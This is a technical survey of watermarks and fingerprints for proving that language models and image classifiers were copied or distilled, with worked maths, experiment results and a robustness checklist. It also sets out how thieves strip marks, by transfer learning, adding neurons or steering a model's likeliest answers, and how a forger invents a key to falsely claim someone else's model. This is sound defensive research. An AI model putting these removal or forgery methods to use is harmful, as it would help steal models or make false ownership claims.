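A language model service has an advantage over a classifier, because it can mark every answer it sends. The French watermark of Gloaguen and colleagues does this by raising the probability of a secret group of tokens, which distorts the text. Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *TextSeal*, start from a scheme by Scott Aaronson and Hendrik Kirchner that leaves the probabilities alone and replaces the random draw:

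1. The service combines the last few tokens, called the window, with a secret key and derives a number R between 0 and 1 for every token in the vocabulary. The numbers look random to an outsider, but the same window and key always give the same ones.
2. The model computes its probability p for each token as usual.
3. The program picks the token with the largest value of R^(1/p).

Here is one step with three candidates:

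| Token | Model's probability p | Number from the key R | R^(1/p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| house | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| home | 0.3 | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| flat | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.08 |

The program writes "home", but over many keys it would still write "house" half the time. The token with the largest R^(1/p) is the one with the smallest −ln R / p. If R is uniform, −ln R / p behaves like the waiting time for an event that happens at rate p. Among several such events, each happens first with probability proportional to its rate, so the program picks each token with probability p.

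To check a text, the owner recomputes R for each of its T tokens and adds up

score = −Σ ln(1 − R)

In unmarked text, R is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so each token adds 1 on average, compared with 1.9 for "home" in the example. The total follows a gamma distribution with mean T and standard deviation √T, which the owner uses to calculate the p-value. An unmarked text of 100 tokens has about a 1 in 6,000 chance of scoring 140 or more.

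How strong the mark is depends on how much choice the model had. Sander and colleagues give a lower limit for marked text:

expected score ≥ T + 0.645 H

H is the entropy summed over all the tokens. It is large when the model spread probability over many possible tokens, and close to zero when it gave nearly all the probability to one token at each step. A 400-token answer with an average entropy of 0.5 per token should score at least 529, a score that about one in 500 million unmarked texts of that length would reach. A mathematical derivation in which each step forces the next has low entropy, so its watermark is much weaker.

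The original scheme always gives the same answer to the same question, and its text can fall into loops. To avoid this, TextSeal switches at random between two keys as it writes, and the detector scores each token under both. The detector also gives more weight to tokens where the model had several plausible choices. In 6,000 comparisons across five languages, people noticed no difference in quality, and the watermark slows token selection by at most 0.3%.

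### How the student inherits the mark

The scheme preserves the model's probabilities on average over all possible keys, but a service always uses the same key. After a given window of tokens, it therefore favors the same next tokens in every answer. Someone without the key cannot detect this from a single answer, but a student model trained on many answers learns the preference. This causes radioactivity, and Sander and other researchers showed in 2024 that the owner can test for it.

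TextSeal includes a test for an owner who still has the marked answers that she suspects the rival used for training. For reasoning models, these include the reasoning traces that come before each answer. She feeds this text to the rival's student model and notes the token it considers most likely at each position. She then scores those tokens with her key and combines the scores into a p-value. She counts each window of tokens only once, because a repeated window gives the same scores and adds no new evidence. A model may also copy a marked phrase from earlier in the text, which would make it seem to carry the mark even if it had never trained on marked text.

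The bias in each prediction can be tiny but still detectable over many windows. If the student's tokens score 1.02 on average, 1,000 windows give a p-value of about 0.26, which is too weak to count as evidence. With 100,000 windows, the same average gives a p-value of about 1 in 6 billion.

Sander and colleagues report that the signal carries over to students trained on marked traces. The owner may not be able to meet the test's two requirements. She needs to know which answers the rival collected, although she can start with the logs of suspicious accounts. She also needs the suspect model to continue text she supplies in the middle of an answer, which is easy with open weights but not allowed by many chat services.

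### Testing without the rival's training text

In the black-box form of the 2024 test, an owner who lacks the traces prompts the suspected student model with her own questions and looks for an excess of favoured tokens in its answers. The test works only on token windows that also appeared in the student's training data, and longer windows are less likely to repeat. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 100,000 windows of one token but 10¹⁵ windows of three. Longer windows therefore make the mark harder for the student to learn, though they also make it harder for outsiders to spot.

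Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026), in *Watermark Basins*, look for the mark in the student's weights instead. They fine-tuned the same starting model twice, once on marked traces and once on unmarked traces from the same teacher. They then took the change in weights from the marked run and removed everything it shared with the change from the unmarked run. The small remainder depended on the key. Shifting the student's weights a short way in this remaining direction destroyed the mark, while much larger shifts in the direction of ordinary training left it detectable. The researchers use "basin" for the region where the student's weights end up.

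Without the suspect's weights, the owner can't measure this movement, but she can estimate its direction from text:

1. She chooses a subject in which the suspect seems to compete with her, such as mathematics, and two separate sets of questions.
2. She has her own model answer the first set many times over, once with the real key and once with each of many decoy keys that she has never used in her service.
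3. She takes a small model that nobody has marked, the probe, and computes how its weights would have to change to make each collection of answers more probable. This gives her one direction for each key.
4. She puts the second set of questions to the suspect and computes the direction for its answers in the same way.
5. She removes the 100 directions in which unmarked models differ most from one another, because these reflect the subject and the style of answering.
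6. She ranks the keys by how closely their directions match the suspect's.

If the suspect never trained on her marked text, the real key is just one more random key and is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. With M decoys,

p = (1 + number of decoys that match at least as well) / (M + 1)

This is the same kind of guarantee as a coin flip or a shuffled training order provides, and it requires no assumptions about the suspect model. However, the number of decoys limits how small the p-value can be. With 999 decoys, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001. Reaching one in a million would take 999,999 decoys, each with its own set of answers from the owner's model.

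Chang and colleagues distilled 1,200 students from a 14-billion-weight DeepSeek model, using reasoning traces for mathematics problems. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, their method and the 2024 test detected these shares:

| Window | 2024 test | Watermark Basins |
|---|---|---|
| One token | 29% | 79% |
| Three tokens | 1.3% | 45% |

The older test also lost most of its power when the teacher had answered at a low temperature, as expected from the entropy formula. The new test still worked after pruning, quantisation and reinforcement learning. Continued training on unmarked text weakened it, because that changes how the student writes, but an owner with access to the weights could still find the mark there easily.

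Paraphrasing is the bigger threat to any mark in the choice of tokens. *Asking Back* (Yang, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which a rival paraphrased the teacher's answers before training on them, which removed the mark but kept the knowledge. The method in *Asking Back* and two others from 2026 therefore put the mark somewhere else.

### Marks in content and behaviour

**Associations hidden in reasoning traces.** *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (Ma, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) uses a second model to rewrite each reasoning trace before the service sends it. The rewritten trace keeps the correct answer but adds an arbitrary association of the form "trigger = target". A student model that trains on enough of these traces should give the target when the owner asks about the trigger. The association is a planted fingerprint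 that the rival adds to its own model through training.

Ma and colleagues report reliable detection with few queries and essentially no false alarms, which is plausible because an independent model would hardly ever produce an arbitrary target. The association might well survive light paraphrasing, because it is part of what the text states. A rival could remove the association by having another model cut everything irrelevant from the traces, or by noticing the same odd statement in thousands of them and deleting it.

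Yang, Ghasemian and colleagues give the teacher model a hidden system prompt that makes it end answers with a follow-up question, such as what the user wants to do with the result. In their first experiment, a small Qwen model that learned from a larger one ended 450 of 452 answers with a question mark. When the same teacher had no such prompt, its student did so in 23 answers.

A Llama model with 70 billion weights taught students from three other families, and a language model judged 35,343 answers. The teacher asked a follow-up question in 91% of its answers. Gemma students did so 89% as often as the teacher, OLMo students 81% as often and Qwen students 45% as often. Students also picked up the habit when only about a fifth of the training answers contained it. When the teacher used set phrases of advice ("Worth noting:") instead of questions, students picked those up too. Twenty people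 who rated the answers hardly distinguished between the versions.

The researchers also reworded the rival's questions before the teacher saw them. The teacher's own rate fell to about 66% of its normal level, and the students' rates ranged from 21% to 112% of what that fall would predict. They leave rewording the answers to future work, which is a harder test because a rival can delete a closing question with a few lines of code. False positives are also a problem, since many chat assistants ask follow-up questions and the habit doesn't depend on a secret key. An owner would need a much more unusual habit to justify accusing anyone.

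**Training on scores.** A rival can also learn from a model without training on any of its text, so no text watermark carries over. The rival's student model writes several answers to a problem, the owner's model grades them, and reinforcement learning makes the student more likely to write the kind of answer that got better grades. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov et al., 2026) mentions reports of rivals using closed models this way.

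Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Radioactive Feedback*, put the mark into the grades. The owner lists features of an answer that can go either of two ways with no effect on quality, such as whether a program works top-down or bottom-up, or whether a geometry proof uses coordinates. She registers a preferred side for each in advance. The grader then returns

grade = ordinary grade ± 5% of the scale

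with a plus if the answer takes the preferred side and a minus if it takes the other. On a 100-point scale, a bottom-up program worth 82 would get 87 and a top-down one 77. The adjustment applies only to answers worth at least 60, and it can't reverse the order of two answers that are more than ten points apart.

Li and colleagues tested one preference at a time on two students. The marked student took the preferred side 6 to 65 percentage points more often than a student that received ordinary grades, and its accuracy changed by −0.3 to +2.1 points. With four preferences at once, the effect was smaller, at 8 to 15 points across nine pairs of student and grader. A 30-billion-weight Qwen model that learned from GPT-6 Astra's grades showed the preferences on problem sets it hadn't trained on.

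To test a suspect, the owner counts how often its correct answers take the preferred sides and ranks the suspect by that count among reference models that never received her grades. At a nominal false-positive rate of 1%, the test flagged all eight marked models and none of the 40 unrelated ones, but with so few unrelated models, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as 7%. The p-value from this ranking is also less reliable than one from ranking the real key among decoy keys, because the decoys come from the same random generator as the real key, while the reference models are whichever ones the owner could get. A code of four preferences has only 16 possible values, so quite a few honest models will lean the same way as hers to some degree, and the case against a suspect depends entirely on how strongly it leans that way.

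All of these tests can work with black-box access:

| Method | What the student inherits | What the owner needs for the test | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 token test | Favoured tokens | Many answers from the suspect | Windows rarely recur |
| Watermark Basins | Favoured tokens | Answers in one subject; answers from her own model under hundreds of decoy keys | Continued training on unmarked text |
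| Trace rewriting | An arbitrary association | A few trigger questions | A rival who cleans the traces |
| Asking Back | A conversational habit | 561 test questions per student in the main experiment | Easy to delete; common in other models |
| Radioactive Feedback | Preferences between equally good solutions | One answer to each test question; a pool of reference models | Few preferences, so weak evidence |

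A text watermark is the best starting point for most services, because it marks every answer with almost no overhead and gives a p-value that doesn't depend on finding comparable models. Trace rewriting complements it well, because a hidden association can survive a paraphrase that destroys the token mark, and the owner can check for it with little effort.

### What further training does to the defences

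These methods help an owner prove copying after the fact. Other defences try to make the model's answers useless as training material, but the evidence that they work has weakened. Javaheri and colleagues argue that earlier studies tested these defences too early. The studies measured how good the student model was straight after distillation, but a serious rival would go on to train it with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

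Antidistillation sampling alters the teacher's choice of tokens so that a student learns less from them. The three strengths tested cut the teacher's own accuracy by 10%, 30% and 86% in relative terms. Immediately after distillation, students of the altered teachers did worse than a student of the unaltered one. After reinforcement learning, the gap had almost closed for the two weaker settings. It remained for the strongest, but that setting also makes the teacher useless to paying customers.

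As another defence, the makers of GPT, Claude and Gemini show users a summary of the model's reasoning and hide the full version. Javaheri and colleagues found that this also gives little protection once the student has gone through reinforcement learning. Students that learned from material based on the summaries were about as good at mathematics as those that learned from the full reasoning. The reinforcement learning experiments used students with at most three billion weights, far smaller than a commercial rival's models.

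The paper tested only prevention. It measured how capable the students became, not whether an owner could still find a watermark in them. The result from Chang and colleagues is more encouraging on detection, since their detection still worked after reinforcement learning. The criticism of timing still applies to detection, so an owner who tests a marking method on a practice student should put the student through reinforcement learning before checking for the mark.

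### What services do in practice

Claude models released since August 2026 mark the text they generate, according to Chang and colleagues. Li and colleagues identify the mark as a version of SynthID-Text, the watermark that Google uses in Gemini. Like TextSeal, SynthID-Text leaves the model's probabilities unchanged on average. European rules now require AI output to carry a mark that machines can detect, and watermarks of this kind are one way to comply. A company that marks its text for that reason can also use the mark to test for distillation.

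When a service marks all its outputs, some of the marked text ends up on the web, because people publish chatbot answers there. A rival who collects web pages for training will pick some of it up, so his model could acquire a trace of the bias even if he never queried the service. A positive result from the Watermark Basins test therefore shows that the suspect model was trained on text written with the owner's key, but not how the rival got that text.

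US security agencies have recommended a different approach. In their advisory accusing six Chinese firms of extracting billions of tokens from American models, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) ask American AI companies to take three immediate actions:

- detect suspicious prompts, accounts and networks, for example new accounts that go straight to their maximum usage
- subtly alter the answers to suspected distillers so that they gain less from them
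- share intelligence with other model providers, cloud platforms and resellers, because a campaign may spread its requests over all of them.

SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes the second recommendation in more detail. A company might reduce the depth of the reasoning, take a different but correct route to the answer or vary the style. It should not tell the account holder, who could then switch to another account. SecureWorld also lists rate limits, output obfuscation, red-teaming and access controls among the measures, but not watermarks.

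The advice on altered answers is therefore meant to prevent copying, but the results of Javaheri and colleagues suggest that mild alterations won't hold back a rival for long. Stronger alterations will hurt honest customers whom the company mistakes for copiers, such as a firm with a legitimate reason to send a million questions on one topic. Refusing a whole subject may work better where the company can do without answering those questions. Javaheri and colleagues mention a rival who reportedly failed to copy Claude Fable 5's cybersecurity skills because the model declines questions on that subject.

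The owner could switch accounts that merely look suspicious to a second watermark key. Their answers would be as good as everyone else's, so an honest customer flagged by mistake would not be harmed. If a rival's model later showed the bias of that key, the owner would know that the text came from those accounts and probably not from the open web. She could even use a separate key for each group of accounts, provided she corrects for the number of keys. With 50 keys, at least one would reach a p-value of 0.001 by chance about 5% of the time.

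## Testing whether a mark can be removed or hidden

A thief can destroy any watermark by damaging the model badly enough, but the model would then no longer be worth stealing. He also gains little if removing the watermark takes as many resources as training his own model. *Rethinking White-Box Watermarks on Deep Learning Models under Neural Structural Obfuscation* (Yan, Pan and colleagues, 2023) therefore sets two limits on attacks. The altered model must stay about as useful as before, and the attack must use fewer resources than training from scratch.

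Under these limits, robustness is a curve showing the lowest detection rate that any attack achieves for each loss of quality a thief might accept. Suppose the owner planted 100 responses and requires 30 matches to detect the mark. The best attack leaves 95 matches at no loss of quality, 60 at a loss of two points and 8 at a loss of five. The mark survives if the thief will give up only two points, but not if he will give up five. A claim such as "survives 90% pruning" describes a single position on the curve, often one where the model is already useless.

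### Scoring an attack

Lukas, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *SoK*, turned this idea into a test for image classifiers. An attack succeeds if

accuracy of the marked model − accuracy of the altered copy ≤ 5 percentage points

and

share of the mark read back from the copy < decision threshold

Five points is a generous allowance. Their CIFAR-10 classifiers were 94.2% accurate, so a copy at 89.2% would make nearly twice as many mistakes.

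To set the threshold, the researchers generated 100 random keys for each scheme and tried them on 30 unmarked CIFAR-10 classifiers and 20 unmarked ImageNet classifiers. They chose a cut-off that an unmarked model would exceed 5% of the time. An owner needs a far stricter cut-off before accusing anyone, and a thief can evade a stricter cut-off more easily, so a mark that fails this test would also fail in a real dispute.

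Lee, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Trigger Set-Based Watermarks Embedded in Deep Neural Networks*, set the threshold for detecting a mark too high. They treated a trigger set as removed once the copy gave fewer than 80% of the planted labels. With 100 random labels and ten classes, 21 matches are enough for a false-positive rate below one in a thousand. Some of the marks they count as broken would still identify a stolen copy, so their raw match rates are more useful than their conclusions about which marks were removed.

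A scheme's settings also matter, because its inventor can say that a critic configured it badly. Lukas and colleagues tried several settings for each scheme and each attack. They let the owner pick the setting with the best worst-case result, then let the attacker pick the most effective attack against that setting.

### Eleven classifier schemes

Lukas and colleagues tested 11 schemes, including Uchida's mark in the weights, the hidden-layer mark of DeepSigns, the abstract images of Adi and colleagues, DAWN and EWE. None survived every attack. On CIFAR-10, attackers could remove each mark with a loss of less than one percentage point of accuracy. On ImageNet they lost at most two points, except with EWE, where they lost three.

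The most effective single attack was transfer learning. The thief takes a public network trained for another task and trains it further on his own images, using the stolen model's answers as labels. This removed every mark on CIFAR-10 and most on ImageNet. Combined with label smoothing, which makes the training labels less definite, it removed all 11 marks on both datasets.

Computing cost is hardly an obstacle. Training the ImageNet classifier from scratch took about 100 hours on one graphics processor, or $43 at the prices the researchers quote. Transfer learning took 23 hours and cost about $10. Data limited attackers more, since a successful attack needed about 5,000 unlabelled images of the right kind for CIFAR-10 and at least 500,000 for ImageNet. Attackers who had only images of other subjects mostly failed. On CIFAR-10 nearly all the marks survived, and on ImageNet the copies were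 too inaccurate to use. An owner whose images are hard to collect, such as scans of a rare disease, is therefore safer than these results suggest.

DeepSigns also failed when a thief shuffled the neurons in a layer, the only one of the 11 schemes to do so. Shuffling doesn't change the model's outputs as long as the thief adjusts the next layer to match. In the earlier worked example, the average activations were 0.5, −0.2, 0.8 and 0.1, and the bits were 1, 0, 1. If a thief reverses the order of the four units, the owner gets 0.1, 0.8, −0.2 and 0.5. Multiplying these by the same three columns gives 0.72, 0.84 and −1.37, so she reads 1, 1, 0. Two of the three bits are wrong, although the mark is still in the model.

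### Trigger sets and the choice of keys

Lee and colleagues tested the output-layer mark of DeepSigns and ten other trigger-set schemes on five image datasets. They assumed a thief who has the marked model and half of the test images, but none of the training data. The thief fine-tunes the model for ten epochs, using those test images and unrelated pictures that he labels with the stolen model.

They also tried a thief who knows which scheme the owner used but not her keys. He trains a small network to produce images like hers, then teaches the stolen model to give other labels to them. These are the results on CIFAR-10:

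| Scheme | Planted labels matched after ordinary fine-tuning | After fine-tuning by a thief who knows the scheme | Accuracy of a filter that looks for keys (guessing: 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSigns, noise images with random labels | 8% | 12% | 100% |
| Abstract images with varied labels | 60% | 54% | 68% |
| Photographs with a noise pattern, one label | 99% | 4% | 100% |
| Images of unrelated things, one label | 99% | 17% | 50% |
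| Ordinary-looking images, specially weighted in training | 1% | 2% | 78% |

The DeepSigns keys fell to the level of guessing on other datasets as well as CIFAR-10. After ordinary fine-tuning, they matched 11% of the time on MNIST and at most 1% of the time on the three datasets with more classes. Rouhani and colleagues had fine-tuned only in small steps. The abstract images did much better than Lee and colleagues' verdict suggests, since 54 out of 100 matched and an owner would need only 21. However, Lukas and colleagues removed that mark by other means.

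The fourth column shows that keys are easier to detect when they come from regions where ordinary images don't fall. A host can train a network to reproduce ordinary photographs and flag any image the network reproduces badly. This method detected the random images of DeepSigns with 93–100% accuracy on all five collections. The ordinary-looking keys in the last row were harder to detect, but fine-tuning erased them almost completely.

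Lee and colleagues recommend giving every key the same label, because the two schemes that did so resisted ordinary fine-tuning best. This helped little against a thief who knew the scheme, as the table shows. Using one label also makes false positives harder to control. For keys with a noise pattern and one label, Lukas and colleagues had to set the CIFAR-10 threshold as high as 49%, compared with 15% for the abstract images.

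### Neurons that do nothing

Yan and colleagues found an attack on white-box marks that needs no data, no training and no knowledge of the mark. The thief adds neurons that don't change the network's answers. The simplest have outgoing weights of zero, which an inspector would notice. The thief can make the additions less conspicuous by using groups of neurons whose contributions cancel out, or by replacing one original neuron with several that together have the same effect. The thief can also shuffle and rescale the neurons to hide the new ones.

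If a thief adds one neuron to a layer of four, the owner of a DeepSigns mark has five activations but a secret matrix with only four rows, and so can't extract the mark. Eight of the nine schemes that Yan and colleagues attacked failed for similar reasons.

To give the schemes a better chance, the researchers then discarded the neurons with the smallest weights until the layer was back to its original size, and tried to read the marks again. For DeepSigns, 47.59% of the bits were wrong, which is close to guessing and above their cut-off of 42.68%, while the classifier's accuracy stayed at 89.94%. Adding fewer than 5% extra neurons pushed the errors in Uchida's mark past the cut-off. RIGA, which replaces the secret matrix with a trained network, also failed.

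Tests that compare models without a planted mark can have the same weakness. DeepJudge decides whether a suspect model is a copy partly by comparing its hidden activations with those of the owner's model. After the researchers restored the layer sizes, two of the three kinds of added neuron pushed all four activation measures past DeepJudge's limits, so the measures no longer indicated a copy. All four still did with the third kind, in which several neurons together replace one.

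How much of this the owner can undo depends on what she has kept. Yan and colleagues wrote a clean-up procedure that merges neurons with proportional incoming weights and deletes those that contribute nothing. It found all the added neurons, but the marks remained unreadable because it couldn't recover the original scale of the weights. They argue that an owner who has the original marked model can compare the two, restore both the order and the scale, and read her mark again with some computation. They treat having the original as exceptional, but it should be normal in a dispute, because an owner has every reason to keep a copy of her own model.

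Other researchers have proposed repairs. *Fostering the Robustness of White-Box Deep Neural Network Watermarks by Neuron Alignment* (2021) uses special inputs to identify each neuron and put a shuffled layer back in order before the owner reads the mark. It predates the attack with added neurons, which Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2026) address in *Why Neural Structural Obfuscation Can't Kill White-Box Watermarks for Good!* Their method, CANON, probes the altered network to find redundant neurons and then rewrites every layer that depends on them. They report that it recovered the watermark in every case, including against combined and extended versions of the attack. These are all variants of a known attack, and a new attack designed with CANON in mind would be a harder test.

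*SELF* (2025) identifies a language model without planting a mark. It computes singular values and eigenvalues from the weights, and these numbers stay the same when a thief reorders the neurons or applies a linear mapping. Adding neurons is a different kind of change, so an owner should test it separately.

### Ten fingerprints against a hostile host

Developers of language-model fingerprints have mostly tested them against ordinary fine-tuning, merging and system prompt changes. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery and colleagues instead consider a host who is trying to avoid detection. The host has the weights, serves the model to paying users and knows how the owner's scheme works, but not the random choices the owner made. They assume he has no other model of equal quality, because he could otherwise serve that one or use it to reword every answer.

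The researchers tested ten schemes on Llama and Qwen models with roughly one and eight billion weights, planting or searching for 16 or 128 fingerprints in each. They measured quality as average accuracy on four tests (instructions, school mathematics, hard science questions and short factual answers), relative to the same model without the attack. The table's main figure is the share of the owner's checks that failed, taken from the researchers' summary. The next column gives the result under a looser rule for matching answers, where they tried one.

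| Scheme | Checks that failed, headline figure | Checks that failed, looser matching | Loss of quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructional Fingerprinting | 100% | 100% | under 5% |
| Chain & Hash | 100% | 95% | under 6% |
| Perinucleus | 100% | 100% | under 5% |
| Implicit Fingerprints (natural questions, longer answers) | 100% | 100% | 5–10% |
| FPEdit | 100% | about 90% | about 10% |
| MergePrint (optimised prompts, then fine-tuning) | 100% | not tried | almost none |
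| RoFL | 100% | not tried | almost none |
| ProFLingo | 100% | not tried | almost none |
| EditMF (facts about invented novels) | 94% | about 95% on Qwen, 70% on Llama | almost none |
| Watermark in one subject area | 65% | not applicable | 8% |

Perinucleus pairs, the best choice against ordinary modification, gave no protection here. An owner who plants them will catch a careless copier, but not a host who knows the published attacks and uses them.

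The percentages count successful single checks, not verdicts on whether a model is a copy. The last scheme is the one by Gloaguen and colleagues, here planted in health questions instead of French. Each of 100 answers passed the check if its p-value was below 0.01. After the attack, 35 answers still passed, compared with about one expected from an unmarked model. If the answers are roughly independent, the probability of 35 passing by chance is below 10⁻⁴⁰. An owner who pooled the answers would therefore still identify the copy, even though the attack raised the median p-value from about 10⁻¹¹ to about 0.05.

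Chain & Hash with looser matching is a similar case on a smaller scale. If 5% of 128 fingerprints survive, the owner has about six. If each answer was drawn from a list of 256 and an independent model's reply could contain only one of them, that model would produce six or more matches about once in 70,000 tests. The evidence is weaker if replies can contain several listed answers. Where every check failed, the owner has no matches to combine.

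### Why the weaknesses are hard to design away

Nasery and colleagues trace the failures to four weaknesses. One is exact matching, which a host can evade by steering the model away from its first choice of words. An owner could instead look for a keyword anywhere in the answer. With this check, the simplest version of the attack hid only 38% of Instructional Fingerprinting's marks, but a stronger version hid 87.5%. An even looser rule would produce more false positives.

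A precaution in Instructional Fingerprinting made it easier for the host to hide the mark. The method also trains the model to reject random messages with an apology, so that false prompts don't trigger the mark. When the host suppressed the planted response, the apology was often the model's next most likely response. Even the mildest change therefore hid about half of the marks in one model and almost 70% in another.

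Steering every answer away from the most likely words would hurt ordinary users, especially those who ask short factual questions. The host can avoid most of this harm by exploiting the second weakness, overconfidence. Fine-tuning makes a model assign much higher probability to a planted response than to its ordinary answers, so the host can intervene only where the probability is suspiciously high. The owner could plant the response more weakly, but later fine-tuning would then erase it sooner. FPEdit, which edits the weights instead of fine-tuning them, leaves the model less overconfident, and hiding its marks reduced the model's quality by about 10% instead of 5%.

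The third weakness, shared by ProFLingo, RoFL and MergePrint, is that their prompts look unnatural. Nasery and colleagues found that perplexity under a very small language model separates RoFL prompts almost perfectly from real conversations between users and chatbots. The search for optimised prompts scores only the response, which favours strange strings, so requiring natural text makes the fingerprint less effective.

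The fourth weakness, leaked statistics, affects marks that consist of a bias spread over many answers. The owner can detect the bias because all the marked answers share it, and a host can learn it for the same reason. Training also spreads the bias beyond the secret subject. When the researchers prompted the health-watermarked model with common English words, nearly 35% of the texts it wrote had p-values below 0.01. A host can use such texts to estimate which words the watermark favours. Perinucleus responses are single words, but they also showed up in a count of how often the model used each word.

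*Inhibitory Attacks on Backdoor-based Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) drops the assumption that the host has only one model. Its host collects a candidate answer from each of several models and scores each candidate by its perplexity under the others. A planted response scores badly because the other models assign it a low probability. This may be the hardest weakness to remove, because the owner can use the response as evidence only if unrelated models wouldn't give it. The host has to run several models for every question, which raises his costs.

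### Replies to these attacks

Several schemes from 2026 address one or more of these weaknesses. The owner needs to know whether the tests of each scheme included an adaptive attacker, one who knows the scheme and designs an attack around it.

*Construction-Driven Injection* uses mixed-language prompts intended to get past a host who filters out odd-looking queries. But the paper assumes an opponent who knows only that some fingerprint exists, not what form it takes. The scheme's exact-start rule also leaves it with the weakness that Nasery and colleagues exploited most often.

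*Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* includes a more natural variant of its multiple-choice prompts that spreads the signal over four or eight pieces of text. The paper tests this variant against a thief who has obtained half of the secret prompts and trains the model to answer them normally. This removes the fingerprint from the prompts he has, but the model still gives the chosen letter on at least 70% of the others in the four-piece version and at least 80% in the eight-piece version. An owner who needs 45 matches out of 100 would still pass. The thief adapts to the fingerprint only in a limited way, since he doesn't filter prompts or interfere with answers as the model generates them.

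Some checks, such as the method of Yang and colleagues, use probabilities instead of matching text. Their paper allows in principle for any change a thief might make, but its experiments cover only system prompts, added documents, reworded questions, fine-tuning, merging and quantisation. Honest developers make all of these changes, and none is an attempt to defeat this test. A host can block EverTracer more simply, by no longer returning the token probabilities it needs.

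Hwang and colleagues also tested their sparser French watermark only against ordinary changes, not against an opponent who adapts to it. Such an opponent matters more here than for the original scheme, because the mark sits where one word is about as good as another, so a host who worked out where to interfere would lose little quality.

*The Shape of Ownership* proposes PROSE, a method that trains the model to organise its answers on one subject according to secret templates, then checks for that organisation in its answers to new, natural questions. This should withstand rewording better than a planted phrase. The threat model rightly assumes that the opponent may know the general design, since an owner can't count on keeping a published method secret. It also assumes that the opponent doesn't know the templates, the questions the owner has kept back or her detection settings, and doesn't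 interfere with the checking itself.

| Method | Weakness it addresses | Opponent considered |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed-language prompts | Unnatural prompts | Knows that a mark exists, but not its form |
| Multiple-choice prompts, natural variant | Unnatural prompts; leaked secrets | Has half of the prompts and trains them away |
| Probability comparison | Exact matching | Ordinary changes only, in the experiments |
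| Sparser French watermark | Poor quality of marked text | Ordinary changes only |
| PROSE | Exact matching; unnatural prompts | Knows the design, but not the templates |

An owner may be better off planting two marks with different weaknesses than looking for a perfect scheme. A host who has to filter prompts, alter confident answers and disguise word statistics at the same time loses some quality with each measure. Nasery and colleagues attacked one scheme at a time, so their figures don't show how much quality a host would lose by combining these measures.

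### A checklist before relying on a mark

The owner should first choose her decision threshold, using unmarked models of the same kind, and keep it fixed. Then she should give a marked copy to colleagues who didn't design the scheme. They should know everything about the scheme except her secret keys and prompts, and try many settings for each attack. Lee and colleagues found that at least five of the 11 schemes they studied failed against a type of attack that the inventors had tested only in a weak version.

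Testers should measure a model's quality in more than one way, because overall accuracy can hide damage. Lukas and colleagues point out that an ImageNet classifier can forget an entire class and lose only about 0.1 percentage points of overall accuracy. Tests of language models should include short factual questions, because accuracy on these drops most when a host interferes with the first few words. Testers should also record computing time and the amount of data used, and try more than one dataset. Lee and colleagues found that marks were generally easier to remove from handwritten-digit classifiers than from classifiers with 100 or more classes, because the attacks ruined the classifiers with more classes before removing the marks.

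| Test | What a failure looks like |
|---|---|
| Fine-tune at several learning rates, including the larger ones from early training | The match rate falls to that of unmarked models while quality hardly changes |
| Prune, quantise and merge, separately and then in sequence | The mark disappears before the model becomes noticeably worse |
| Shuffle, rescale and add neurons (white-box marks) | The reading procedure stops with an error, or about half the bits are wrong, although the model's answers are identical |
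| Train another network on the marked model's answers, starting from a public pretrained one | The new network is nearly as accurate and matches the mark only by chance |
| Mix the secret inputs with real customer requests and try to filter them out | A filter catches most of them while rejecting hardly any real requests |
| Compare the model's confidence in planted responses and in ordinary answers | The planted responses stand out |
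| Interfere with the model's likeliest answers, then apply the owner's own matching rule | Matches fall below the threshold at a loss of quality that a thief would accept |
| Look for the mark in answers to questions outside its secret subject | It appears well above the chance rate, so a host can study it |
| Give the testers half of the secret prompts | Training these away also removes the half they never saw |
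| Combine the marked model's answers with those of an unrelated model | The planted responses vanish while the answers stay good |
| Run every check on unmarked models too | Some of them pass, so the threshold is too low |

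## Guarding against false ownership claims

An ownership test must also protect developers who have copied nothing. An accuser may make a false claim to push a rival off the market, or to counter the real owner's claim after stealing her model. An honest owner makes false accusations by chance, at a rate she can calculate or measure, but a dishonest accuser chooses evidence that will make the innocent model fail the test.

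### Inventing a key for someone else's model

Anyone who can see a model's weights can invent a key that reads any message from them. In Uchida's mark and the hidden-layer mark of DeepSigns, each bit is the sign of a list of numbers from the model multiplied by a column of the secret matrix. Suppose the list is

w = (0.1048, 0.1316, 0.1148, −0.1190)

and the forger wants to read 1, 0, 1. For each 1 he writes a column with the same signs as w, and for each 0 he reverses all the signs:

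| Bit wanted | Column the forger writes | Product with w | Bit read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1, 1, −1) | 0.1048 + 0.1316 + 0.1148 + 0.1190 = 0.4702 | 1 |
| 0 | (−1, −1, −1, 1) | −0.4702 | 0 |
| 1 | (1, 1, 1, −1) | 0.4702 | 1 |

A false claimant who writes the key after seeing the weights can make every bit come out as he wants without changing the model. With 128 columns in the key, he could spell out his company's name. The usual 1 in 2¹²⁸ chance of such a match applies only to a key chosen independently of the weights.

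A judge might notice that all these columns differ only in sign. The forger can avoid this by drawing each column at random, as an honest owner does, and flipping its signs whenever it gives the wrong bit. For example, if he needs a 1 and the random column (0.3, −1.1, 0.7, 0.4) gives −0.081, he uses (−0.3, 1.1, −0.7, −0.4) instead.

Yao, Song and Jin (2026), in *Hashed Watermark as a Filter*, tested a version of this attack in which the forger picks a random message and trains a key to match it without changing the model's weights. On image classifiers with Uchida's watermark, the forged key extracted every bit of that message correctly.

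Trigger sets are even easier to forge. A forger can send 100 noise images to a rival's service, record the answers and present the list as his own trigger set, which the rival's model will match perfectly. He can also use optimised prompts to falsely claim an open language model, since anyone with the weights can search for such prompts.

### Commitments, hashes and originals

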